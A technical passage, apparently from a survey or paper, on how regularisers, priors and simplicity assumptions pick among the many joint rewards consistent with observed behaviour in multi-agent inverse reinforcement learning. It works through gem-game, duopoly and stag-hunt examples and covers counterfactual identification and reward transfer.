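After obtaining the marginal rewards from the critic, MAMQL fits a joint reward whose averages over the other agents' actions match them. It minimises the squared mismatch plus its second regulariser, β(R). Many joint rewards make the mismatch zero, so β(R) largely determines which one the analyst reports. Haynam and colleagues do not specify its form, so the calculations below use penalties common elsewhere.

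MAMQL's performance is no help in choosing the regulariser β(R), because the joint reward never feeds back into the critics. Changing β(R) changes the reported reward but not what the learned agents do or how much they earn.

### What three common penalties select

For a fixed state and one of the agent's own actions, let p_j be the probability that the others take joint action j, r_j the agent's reward if they do, and c the marginal reward. The constraint is Σ p_j r_j = c. Suppose for now that it must hold exactly, so that the penalty only chooses among rewards that satisfy it.

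A plain squared norm, Σ r_j², is the most familiar penalty. Minimising it with a multiplier for the constraint makes r_j proportional to p_j, and the constraint then sets the scale:

r_j = c p_j / Σ_k p_k².

The partner's most common actions get the largest rewards, whatever the agent actually cares about.

An analyst might instead penalise the average squared reward on sampled play, Σ p_j r_j², which gives common actions more weight. The probabilities now cancel, so r_j = c for every j, and the reward does not depend on the other agents.

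The third penalty is the sum of absolute values, Σ |r_j|, which people use when they want most entries to be zero. One unit of reward against action j adds p_j to the average, so putting all the reward on the partner's most frequent action reaches c with the smallest penalty. That entry becomes c divided by the action's probability, and the rest become zero.

In the one-choice gem game, the partner steps on a purple gem with probability 0.2, and going for purple has a marginal reward of 1.2. The table gives the agent's reward for going for purple under each penalty. The last column gives the marginal reward that each penalty implies if the partner starts stepping on a gem 90% of the time.

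| | Partner stays off | Partner steps on | Average at 0.2 | Average at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Smallest plain squares | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| Smallest weighted squares | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Smallest absolute sum | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.15 |

All four rewards fit the critic exactly, but two of the penalties select rewards that wrongly make purple gems less attractive when the partner cooperates more.

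The regularisers do worse on the driving example, where a crash is worth −4 to the driver and pulling out has a marginal reward of 1.4 when the other driver slows 90% of the time. The plain norm gives a crash a reward of 0.17, the weighted norm gives it 1.4 and the absolute sum gives it 0. An analyst who read any of these as the driver's preferences would conclude that the driver doesn't mind crashing.

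### Why none of them finds the cooperation

These errors all arise because, under each penalty, the selected reward is the marginal reward of the agent's own action multiplied by a non-negative weight that depends only on the other agents' actions.

A reward of this form can't describe an agent whose best action depends on its partner's. The true agent earns 1 for a gem of its own colour whatever the partner does, so it prefers that gem when the partner stays off and a purple one when the partner steps on. With the plain norm, the learned reward is higher for purple than for the agent's own colour both when the partner stays off (1.41 against 1.18) and when the partner steps on (0.35 against 0.29). In a longer game, the partner could still affect the agent's best action through the next state, but never through the immediate reward.

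This result arises because the regulariser treats each of the agent's own actions separately. A penalty that linked those actions could select a different candidate, but the analyst would have to know which link to build in.

### Penalties that compete with the fit

MAMQL doesn't require an exact fit. If β(R) is a number β times the plain squared norm, the solution becomes

r_j = c p_j / (Σ_k p_k² + β).

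At β = 0.1, the gem rewards fall to 1.23 and 0.31. They average 1.05 instead of 1.2, so the reward breaks the constraint slightly. As β approaches zero, this shrinkage disappears, but the penalty still selects the exact-fit solution in the table rather than the true reward.

The absolute sum, by contrast, sets the whole row to zero whenever the marginal reward is smaller than β/(2p_max), where p_max is the probability of the partner's most frequent action. The agent's weaker preferences are then left out of the report.

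Shrinkage also depends on how often the agent takes a given action in a given state. MAMQL averages the mismatch over sampled play, so a state-action pair that makes up a share w of the samples has weight w in the fit. If the penalty counts every entry of the reward table equally, β/w replaces β in the formula. With β = 0.001, the gem rewards would average 99% of the correct marginal reward if the pair made up a tenth of the samples, but only 40% if it made up a thousandth. The inferred rewards would therefore understate how much rare situations, including most dangerous ones, matter to the agent.

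### Selection without a penalty

Even without β(R), one of the candidate rewards must still be chosen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes this point about linear programming for a single agent. The linear program's feasible set contains uninformative rewards, such as a constant reward, and whether the solver returns one can depend on how it breaks ties.

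Gradient descent also selects among the candidates, even with no penalty. The gradient of the squared mismatch with respect to r_j is −2(c − Σ_k p_k r_k) p_j, so every step moves the table of rewards along the direction p. A table that starts at zero therefore ends at the plain-norm solution, 1.41 and 0.35. If it starts at 0.5 and −0.3, it ends at 1.51 and −0.05. The starting point's component in the null space never changes, because the gradient has no component there.

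The choice of optimiser also affects which rewards are selected. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each entry's step by the typical size of that entry's past gradients. This cancels the factor p_j, so two rewards that start at zero rise together and both end at 1.2. An analyst could therefore switch from the plain norm's solution to the weighted norm's by changing one line of training code.

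The history of training can also affect which rewards are selected. Suppose the partner's learned policy is at first equally likely to step on a gem or not, and plain gradient descent has already brought both rewards to 1.2. If the partner's probability of stepping on a gem then falls to 0.2 while the critic still implies a marginal reward of 1.2, the weighted average of the two rewards already matches it, so the gradient is zero and the rewards don't change. Training from scratch with the final policy would have given 1.41 and 0.35.

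In a neural network, changing one parameter changes the reward in many states, and no equally simple formula gives the resulting reward. Haynam and colleagues also used modest dropout, which switches off random units during training, in the networks for Gems. In a table, dropping entries at random adds a penalty proportional to Σ p_j² r_j². If that penalty were used to break ties, it would select 0.75 and 3, which at least gets the direction right. Real dropout acts on hidden units, so this calculation doesn't predict what MAMQL learned, but it suggests that a setting chosen to prevent overfitting could change the reported reward for cooperation substantially.

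### Reading a penalty as a prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards and updates it on the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping the whole updated distribution. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the single most probable reward, and show that most earlier IRL algorithms can be described as doing the same.

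The penalties above also correspond to priors. For the plain squared norm, the prior treats the rewards as independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. The weight β is the variance of the noise in the marginal reward divided by the variance of the prior. The absolute sum corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. It produces exact zeros because the reported estimate is the peak of the posterior. The full posterior assigns zero probability to a reward being exactly zero.

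The weighted norm corresponds to a strange prior, with variances proportional to 1/p_j. The analyst would have to be less certain about the agent's reward for the partner's rarer actions. If the partner changed its habits, the analyst would have to revise those beliefs about the agent's reward before seeing the agent do anything.

Keeping the whole distribution shows how little the data have contributed. Suppose each gem reward has a prior standard deviation of 5. After the analyst learns the marginal reward exactly, the estimated reward for going together is 0.35 with a standard deviation of 4.85, barely narrower than the prior. The predicted marginal reward for a partner who cooperates 90% of the time is 0.46, give or take 4.2. The true value of 5.4 is well within the range this distribution allows. Reporting only the point estimate would give the same number, but without the spread, readers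 could mistake it for something learned from the data.

With this prior, more demonstrations would determine the average more precisely, but they would never change the analyst's beliefs about the null space.

A better prior would make the prediction much more accurate. If the analyst penalises squared distance from a guess of 0 and 5 instead of from zero, the selected rewards are 0.24 and 5.06, and the prediction for the more cooperative partner is 4.6. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from the guess, which the data moved by about 0.2.

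Choi and Kim's result means that an analyst can describe most penalties as priors after the fact, but a penalty chosen to keep training stable doesn't necessarily reflect what anyone believes about the agent. A fair test is whether the analyst would have believed the prior before choosing the algorithm. Few people would believe a prior under which drivers are nearly indifferent to crashing.

### Which reward is simplest

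When a penalty doesn't express a belief that anyone would endorse about the reward, it is usually defended as a preference for simplicity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies a single soft agent whose reward may change over time. The method minimises a chosen loss over all the rewards that induce the observed policy, and the paper cites Occam's razor for preferring the reward that switches least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and keeps one reward for as long as it is consistent with the behaviour. This provably finds the minimum number of switches. Several rewards may achieve that minimum, and the algorithm may return any of them.

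If an agent's goals really do change rarely, this preference contains information about the agent. But Shehab and colleagues also note that researchers have no consensus on how to select a reward from the feasible set, and the gem game shows why simplicity alone won't create one. Different measures of simplicity favour different rewards:

- **Fewest non-zero entries.** The true reward of 0 and 6 ties with 1.5 and 0. The absolute sum, which people often use as a stand-in for this count, breaks the tie in favour of the wrong one.
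- **Fewest distinct values.** This gives 1.2 and 1.2.
- **Lowest rank.** Shehab and colleagues minimise the rank of a matrix to find rewards built from few features. Put the agent's own actions in the rows of the reward table and the partner's in the columns. The lowest-rank tables that fit are exactly those in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The true table has rank 2, so this measure rules it out.

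The true reward, 6 points if both agents stand on purple gems, has a short description in English because English has words for the agents and for standing on things together. The penalties in the table, however, apply to a list of numbers in which "together" is one column among others.

### The argument that a good penalty resolves the ambiguity

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes regularisation in IRL as selecting one explanation from several. Someone who hopes for more, and wants to read the selected reward as the agent's own, needs an argument like this:

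1. The marginal rewards are correct, so the agent's true joint reward satisfies the constraints.
2. Exactly one of the rewards that satisfy the constraints has the smallest penalty.
3. The agent's true reward has the smallest penalty of all those that satisfy the constraints.
4. Therefore the selected reward is the agent's true reward.

The argument is valid. Whether the marginal rewards are correct depends on φ, and the bus owner showed how that can fail. Uniqueness is easy to arrange, since any squared norm that gives weight to every entry guarantees it. (The absolute sum does not: if the partner's two actions are equally likely, any split of the reward between them costs the same.)

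The regulariser then selects the true reward only if that reward has the smallest penalty among the remaining candidates. In the gem game, this condition fails for all three penalties. The true rewards have a sum of squares of 36, compared with 2.1 for the pair that the plain norm selects.

Skalse and Abate prove that changing the penalty can't solve this problem in general. An analyst who uses any rule to select one reward from those that fit the data can answer a question correctly for every possible true reward only if all the rewards that fit the same data already agree on the answer. If two rewards produce the same data, the rule returns the same reward in both cases, so the analyst's answer can't be right for both unless they share the same answer. Here, an agent with rewards of 0 and 6 behaves identically to one with rewards of 1.2 and 1.2, so no penalty can distinguish them.

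Skalse and Abate note that picking a reward from the middle of the feasible set can halve the worst possible error, but no more than halve it. If the analyst knows that no gem has a negative reward, the candidate reward pairs run from (1.5, 0) to (0, 6). The midpoint, (0.75, 3), is never off by more than 3, whereas either end could be off by 6.

A weaker claim is that true rewards are *usually* simple or sparse. Skalse and Abate show that, for this to be enough, the true reward must be likely to lie in the simple set, the method must pick from that set, and the data must distinguish the rewards within it. The gem game fails the last condition. Its true reward is sparse, but an analyst who knew this would still have to choose between (0, 6) and (1.5, 0).

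Selection works when it adds a fact about the agent that the data lack. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* selects the reward that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse. In the gem game, suppose that the partner never steps on a purple gem in the baseline and that rewards can't be negative. Maximising the gap for going for purple then reduces the reward for going alone to 0, so the reward for going together must be 6. This is the true reward, and the analyst found it because they knew that the agent does worse without its partner. If the agent had been indifferent to its partner, the same rule would still have returned 0 and 6, which would have been wrong.

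Features can also encode such a fact. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* describes selecting the compatible reward closest to a set of chosen features. The remaining distance measures what the features miss. If the features are "both agents on purple" and "collected a gem of its own colour", the distance is zero and the weights are 6 and 1. If the first feature is instead "went for purple", the distance is also zero, with weights of 1.2 and 1, so a good fit doesn't show that the analyst chose the right features.

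### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. The agent is soft, with a known temperature and correct beliefs about its partner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the map from rewards to policies a planner, which includes the agent's rationality and biases. They ask whether a preference for simplicity can identify the planner and the reward together.

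In the gem game, an agent with rewards of 0 and 6 that correctly expects cooperation 20% of the time values purple at 1.2, and so does an agent with rewards of 0 and 3 that wrongly expects it 40% of the time. The agent's choices don't even determine the sign of its reward. An agent that earns −6 for going together and −1 for its own gem, and softly *minimises* its reward, makes the same choices as the true agent.

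Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that any reward fits any policy under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy directly. Theorems of this kind usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations. So they measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that generates both, and consider three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere
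- a planner that greedily maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise
- a planner that greedily minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest planner-reward pair that produces the policy. A short program can run that simplest pair to obtain the policy, and another can wrap the policy in one of the degenerate forms. If the programming language can express these operations briefly, the degenerate pair is longer by at most a small constant. By the same reasoning, reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds very little length, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

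The last step is the conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is not close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a reasonable account of a person must specify the strength of every bias in every situation. They add that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

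Penalising the reward alone is worse. If the planner is free, every penalty in the gem table selects a reward of zero, because zero has the smallest norm and a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about limiting the complexity of the reward but not the planner. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the policy.

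MAMQL fixes the planner by assuming that agents follow Boltzmann policies. This rules out a reward of zero for an agent with visible preferences, and it rules out agents that minimise their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore does not explain the failures in the gem game, which occur even when the analyst knows the planner perfectly. But behaviour can't confirm that the assumed planner is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong for people, whose mistakes are systematic, and Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may not fit their Boltzmann policies.

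Another reply disputes the conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than the simplest program that produces the person's behaviour. The evidence for the conjecture shows only that such an account is complex. If people have something like goals and a way of pursuing them, the simplest program might contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one because they contain that program plus some extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a reasonable pair also contains information about which actions are mistakes, which adds length unless a simple calculation can recover it from behaviour. No one has found such a calculation, but that is weak evidence that none exists, so the question seems open.

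The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but "nearly as simple" may still allow a large difference in probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so if reversing both signs adds ten bits, the original is about a thousand times more probable. However, the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could even design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program, but one would already have to know the answer to do so.

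They propose adding "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They suggest that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

They also sketch a way to use evidence other than behaviour. Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and have inferred from his confidence that his cards are better. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants the money. If it instead estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, that would suggest that she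 wants Bob to win. To tell these apart, we would need to know that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that.

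## When the choice of reward changes predictions

Economists call a prediction about a changed situation a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, call a counterfactual identified when all the payoff functions consistent with the data predict the same response. They review results showing that, for a single agent, behaviour after a known addition to the reward is identified, but behaviour after a change in the transition probabilities usually isn't.

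### Known additions and new dynamics

Suppose a tax or bonus adds a known amount g(s, a) to the agent's reward. Write δ(s) for the resulting change in the agent's soft value. The new action-values are Q(s, a) + g(s, a) + γ E[δ(s′)], and putting them into the log-sum-exp gives

δ(s) = log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(g(s, a) + γ E[δ(s′)]).

The analyst knows everything in this equation except δ, and the equation has only one solution, by the same shrinking argument used for the soft Bellman equation. The new policy is proportional to π(a | s) exp(g(s, a) + γ E[δ(s′)]). The original reward appears in neither formula, so every feasible reward leads to the same prediction. The analyst also learns δ, which is how much better or worse off the agent will be.

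However, g has to be in the same units as the reward, so a tax of 100 dollars is a known addition only if the analyst knows how many of those units 100 dollars is worth.

New dynamics are different because potential shaping depends on the transition probabilities. Two feasible rewards differ by Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where the expectation uses the old probabilities. These terms no longer cancel in a new environment, where the agent still pays the old expected value of Φ but gets Φ back with the new probabilities. This leaves a bonus of

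γ (E_new[Φ(s′)] − E_old[Φ(s′)])

on every action whose consequences have changed, and the bonus generally affects what the agent does.

The earlier bus owner example illustrates both results. In the first case, replacing an engine costs 1 more. In the second, a better design gives a new engine a 50% chance of still being new after one period of use. The table gives the probability that the owner replaces a worn engine under three rewards that fit the original behaviour exactly.

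| Reward | Original | Replacing costs 1 more | New engines last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of the choice probabilities | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Replacing pays zero | 50% | 32% | 64% |
| Smallest squares | 50% | 32% | 47% |

If new engines last longer, we would expect an owner to replace worn ones more readily, and the second reward predicts this. Under the first, the owner is myopic and the predicted replacement rate doesn't change. The third, which a light χ² penalty selects, makes a worn engine more valuable than a new one and so predicts fewer replacements. The direction of the predicted response therefore depends on the regulariser.

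Rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well give the same predictions after a change in dynamics only if, for every action a, the matrix (I − γP(a))(I − γP(J))⁻¹ stays the same, where J is any fixed reference action. Kalouptsidi and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional. Rolland and colleagues give a less strict condition for when several environments have been observed. Predictions in a new environment don't depend on the choice of reward exactly when observing the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In their model of a firm's investment, the reward can't be identified because productivity evolves independently of the firm's actions. Yet observing firms whose productivity shocks have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 is enough to predict a firm's behaviour at 0.6.

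Some changes to the reward itself are unsafe too. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, prove that if the new reward is a linear function of the old one plus a known amount, very few changes are identified whatever the transition probabilities: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same number, and shifting every reward by the same amount. A percentage subsidy isn't among them, because its size depends on a cost that the data don't determine. Cutting the bus owner's cost of replacing a worn engine by 10% would be worth 0.07 under the first reward in the table and nothing under the second.

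Kalouptsidi and colleagues also give an example with real data, on whether American landowners plant crops. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero in order to estimate the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices to estimate the costs that had been set to zero, and rejected the assumption that they were zero. The two versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting rise in crop returns. But when the cost of replanting crops rises, as it might under a fertiliser tax, they predict responses in opposite directions.

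### A duopoly with two explanations

In a game, when the other agents change their behaviour, both the transition probabilities and the marginal reward in an agent's induced problem change. The result about known additions therefore applies to a prediction only while the other agents keep their old policies.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues demonstrate this with two firms that each decide every period whether to be active in a market. The state is which firms were active in the previous period. A firm's payoff can depend on both firms' current and previous actions, so there are 16 possible payoffs. In a symmetric equilibrium, the firms share one policy, with a single probability of being active in each of the four states. Behaviour can therefore identify only four payoff parameters, which matches the general count for games.

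The true model and the alternative model have different payoff functions but produce the same equilibrium. In the true model, an active firm earns 1.2 if it is alone in the market and −1.2 if its rival is also active. A firm that was inactive pays 0.2 to enter, and one that leaves receives 0.1. In the alternative model, every payoff is zero unless both firms are active. When both are active, a firm earns −0.506 if neither was active before, −1.11 if only its rival was, 1.51 if only the firm itself was, and −0.399 if both were.

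Now raise the cost of entry by 0.25 in both models. The table gives the probability that a firm is active.

| Active in the previous period | Baseline | Rival's policy fixed, both models | New equilibrium, true model | New equilibrium, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
| Only the rival | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.243 |
| Only the firm itself | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.983 | 0.836 |
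| Both firms | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.612 |

If the rival's policy stays fixed, the higher cost is a known addition to a single agent's reward, and the models make the same predictions in every state. Once both firms adjust to each other, the models' predictions differ. When neither firm was active, the true model predicts that the probability of entry rises from the baseline of 0.576 to 0.634, while the alternative predicts that it falls to 0.516.

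A higher cost encourages entry in the true model because it also deters firms from challenging an incumbent. Becoming the only active firm is therefore worth more, and firms compete harder for an empty market. This incentive is much weaker in the alternative model, where being alone in the market pays nothing.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the disagreement by the change in the transition process that each firm faces, but changes in the marginal payoffs also contribute. In the true model's new equilibrium, the probability that a rival enters against an incumbent falls from 0.305 to 0.207. This fall raises the incumbent's expected payoff in the current period by 0.24 under the true payoffs but lowers it by 0.15 under the alternative ones.

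The two models' predictions would still disagree if the analyst knew the rival's new policy. Suppose the rival follows the true model's new equilibrium, with a discount factor of 0.9, which reproduces the published probabilities. A firm with the true payoffs would then enter an empty market with probability 0.634, while a firm with the alternative payoffs would enter with probability 0.52. The true model's new equilibrium is therefore not an equilibrium of the alternative model, so the disagreement doesn't come from choosing different equilibria of the same game.

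### How far the example generalises

Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider it reasonable to conjecture that counterfactuals in dynamic games are generically not identified, but say they have not investigated this formally. One obstacle is that their single-agent conditions compare transition probabilities before and after a change. In a game, each agent's transition probabilities depend on the equilibrium, so an analyst can't check the conditions without first solving for the new equilibrium. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* later said they had shown non-identification in games, which overstates what one example and a conjecture establish.

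If the joint rewards are completely unrestricted, however, a short argument supports the conjecture for known additions and changes in dynamics:

1. Suppose the predicted new equilibrium has agent j behaving differently in some state s.
2. Take another agent i and one of its actions in s. Change its joint reward for that action by amounts that average to zero under the others' old policies but not under their new ones. This is always possible, because the old and new probabilities differ.
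3. The changed reward fits the original behaviour exactly as well as before, since every marginal reward in the original game is the same.
4. In the new situation, the marginal reward of that one action is different and all the others are the same. If the agent has at least two actions in every state, potential shaping can't produce such a change, so agent i's best response changes.
5. The predicted equilibrium is therefore not an equilibrium under the changed reward.

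So any such counterfactual that changes any agent's behaviour is unidentified. The argument also puts no limit on the error, because the change in step 2 can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a single agent whose reward depends on the next state. If the data reveal only the average reward over next states, the learned reward can take any value in a new environment wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Here, the other agents' actions play the role of the next state.

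The argument relies on rewards that an analyst might rule out. In the alternative duopoly model, a firm does best when a new competitor joins it in the market, which few economists would believe of a real firm. If such payoffs are excluded, whether a counterfactual is identified depends on which exclusions are made, and the conjecture remains open in that case.

### Guarantees for transferring a learned reward

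Machine-learning researchers study the same question under the name "reward transfer". An agent trained on the learned reward in a new environment should earn nearly as much of the expert's true reward as the expert would there. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if the agent's shortfall is at most ε in each of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the case where the analyst has only finitely many demonstrations, from experts who have the same reward but act in different environments.

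Rolland and colleagues' rank condition for two environments is then not enough. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in the second of two states. Its actions don't affect where it goes in the first environment, and have a tiny effect in one state of the second environment. The agent acts almost uniformly at random in both, so the opposite reward, −1 in the second state, fits almost perfectly even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in the second state, it would leave 34% of the time with the true reward and 64% of the time with the opposite reward.

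To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use angles. The potential-shaping changes for each environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. Any two of these subspaces share the constant shifts, which are harmless. If they also come close to each other in some other direction, a small error in the estimated policies can become a large error in the reward. The second principal angle, θ, measures how far apart they are once the shared direction is set aside. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

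ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the environment, the size of the rewards and the type of regularisation. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. A reward learned in only one environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones, with a bound that depends on the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new.

These bounds are more useful for choosing environments than for predicting the loss. For ordinary entropy regularisation, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ the temperature. With R and τ equal to 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their bounds cover the worst case. In their grid experiments, one expert faced wind from the north and the other faced wind from the east. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned reward transferred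 better to a grid with wind from the south.

When demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick each environment from a fixed set, favouring those that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. They bound the loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second, which more demonstrations cannot reduce, comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment in the set reveals.

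This was tested on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. When 100 demonstrations were spread over ten uniformly diverse environments, the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments was 0.03. When all 100 came from one environment, it was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.15 from copying the expert's policy from one environment without inferring a reward. This can happen when the method selects the wrong reward from the feasible set and then optimises it in a new environment.

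*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in estimating a reward affect the value function in a new environment. It first fixes one feasible reward with an anchor, which specifies the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. A simple method would then estimate this reward and plug it into the new problem. The paper's minimax method instead solves for the reward and the new value function together, which removes the direct first-order effect of a poor fit in the first environment. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with scarce expert data, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the new state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy improved much less, and its shortfall from the optimum fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

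Hao and colleagues say they do not try to resolve every ambiguity in the reward. In the simulator, their anchor is giving no treatment. If an analyst misjudges how the value of withholding treatment varies with the patient's condition, better estimation will only bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward.

All three transfer studies assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. In a game, the marginal reward can change between environments even when the joint reward stays the same. If we watch an agent with two groups of partners and treat each group as a separate environment, the marginal reward generally differs between the groups, so the two-environment guarantee doesn't apply.

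### Which uses are safe

An analyst who can't avoid the ambiguity can report all the predictions it allows. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, construct this set of predictions for games whose payoffs the data only partly determine. Their method allows for several equilibria and for changes in the payoffs or the number of players. Liao and colleagues likewise keep a set of feasible rewards for entropy-regularised Markov games when the data don't identify a single reward, with a limit on the reward's size. The set can be too wide to be useful, though reporting it is still more honest than reporting only the value the regulariser selects. In the gem game with non-negative rewards, the marginal reward for going for purple with a partner who cooperates 90% of the time could be anything from 0.15 to 5.4.

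Whether any of this matters depends on what the analyst wants to do with the reward:

| Use | Does the choice among feasible rewards matter? |
|---|---|
| Imitating the agent in the same game with the same partners | No. All feasible rewards lead to the same policy. |
| Predicting the agent with the same partners, who keep their policies | Not after a known addition to its reward. Usually yes if the environment's dynamics change, or if the addition is a percentage of an unknown cost. |
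| Predicting the agent with new partners | Yes, even in a game with a single choice, because the marginal reward changes with the partners' policies. |
| Redesigning incentives when the agents respond to one another | Yes. A prediction that holds the partners' policies fixed is reliable only for the agents' first reaction, before they expect anyone else to change. |

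## Assumptions and data that determine more of the reward

To predict how an agent will behave with new partners, an analyst needs more constraints on its joint reward than its behaviour with one set of partners provides. These can come from an assumption about the agent or from more varied data. They rule out some of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, whereas a penalty only ranks those rewards. A false assumption may rule out the true reward.

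### Soft choice instead of exact equilibrium

The counts so far have relied on one such assumption, that agents choose softly. Freihaut and Ramponi show how much it adds with a stag hunt in which both hunters have the same payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | A | C |
| Hunt hare | B | D |

If both hunters always choose stag and the analyst assumes a Nash equilibrium, the analyst can infer only that A is at least B for each hunter. Very different games satisfy this inequality. With A = 2, B = C = 0 and D = −1, stag is better whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. With A = B = 2, C = −1 and D = −10, one hunter choosing stag and the other hare becomes an equilibrium.

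Now suppose the hunters are soft and the true payoffs are A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0. The first hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Freihaut and Ramponi give them regularisation parameters of 0.5 and 1. They present these as weights on entropy, but the probabilities come out right only if the parameters multiply the payoffs, which makes the first hunter the less consistent one. Dividing each hunter's log-odds of choosing hare by its parameter gives

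0.89(B − A) + 0.11(D − C) = −2.53

0.78(B − A) + 0.22(D − C) = −2.09

The solution is B − A = −2.97 and D − C = 1.03, close to the true −3 and 1. The paper prints B − A as 3, which has the wrong sign. These values rule out both of the strange games above. The four payoffs remain unknown, because adding the same number to A and B, or to C and D, changes neither equation.

Soft choice gives only one equation per hunter. The analyst can combine the two equations because the hunters share a payoff table, and the equations differ because each hunter faces a different partner. If both parameters were 1, both hunters would choose stag 94% of the time and the equations would be the same. Even in this example the partners are rather similar, so the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the choice frequencies. If the first hunter had chosen stag 79% of the time instead of 78%, the estimate of D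 − C would have been 2.33.

The analyst also has to know how consistent each hunter is. Assuming a consistency parameter of 1 for both would give estimates in which A exceeds B by 0.44 and C exceeds D by 7.94. Stag would then be the better choice whatever the partner did, so the game would not be a stag hunt. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to infer the temperature along with the rewards in zero-sum games. Doubling every payoff and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so the method takes the overall size of the reward parameters as given.

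A mixed Nash equilibrium also gives equations, since a player mixes only between actions it values equally. In this game each hunter would choose stag 25% of the time, so A − B is three times D − C. This indifference condition doesn't determine the size of either difference, because it still holds when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number.

### Rewards that add separate terms

Another option is to assume that the agent's own action and the others' actions contribute separately:

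R_i(s, a_i, a_-i) = u(s, a_i) + w(s, a_-i).

Freihaut and Ramponi take this form, called linearly separable, from work on stochastic games in the 1980s. When the agent compares two of its own actions, w cancels, so in a game with a single choice the |A| − 1 independent probabilities determine u up to a constant, however many other agents there are, but give no information about w.

To learn w as well, Freihaut and Ramponi assume a zero-sum game. (They write the condition as R¹ = R², which describes a team; it should be R¹ = −R².) The second player's choices then determine w up to a constant, just as the first player's determine u. With |A| and |B| actions, there are |A| + |B| − 1 unknowns and |A| + |B| − 2 equations, so only a harmless constant remains undetermined.

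They conclude that the reward is identifiable up to an additive constant, but this holds only for one state at a time. With several states, the equations also contain the unknown values of the next states. There are |S|(|A| + |B| − 1) unknowns and |S|(|A| + |B| − 2) equations, which leaves at least |S| free dimensions, as many as for a single agent.

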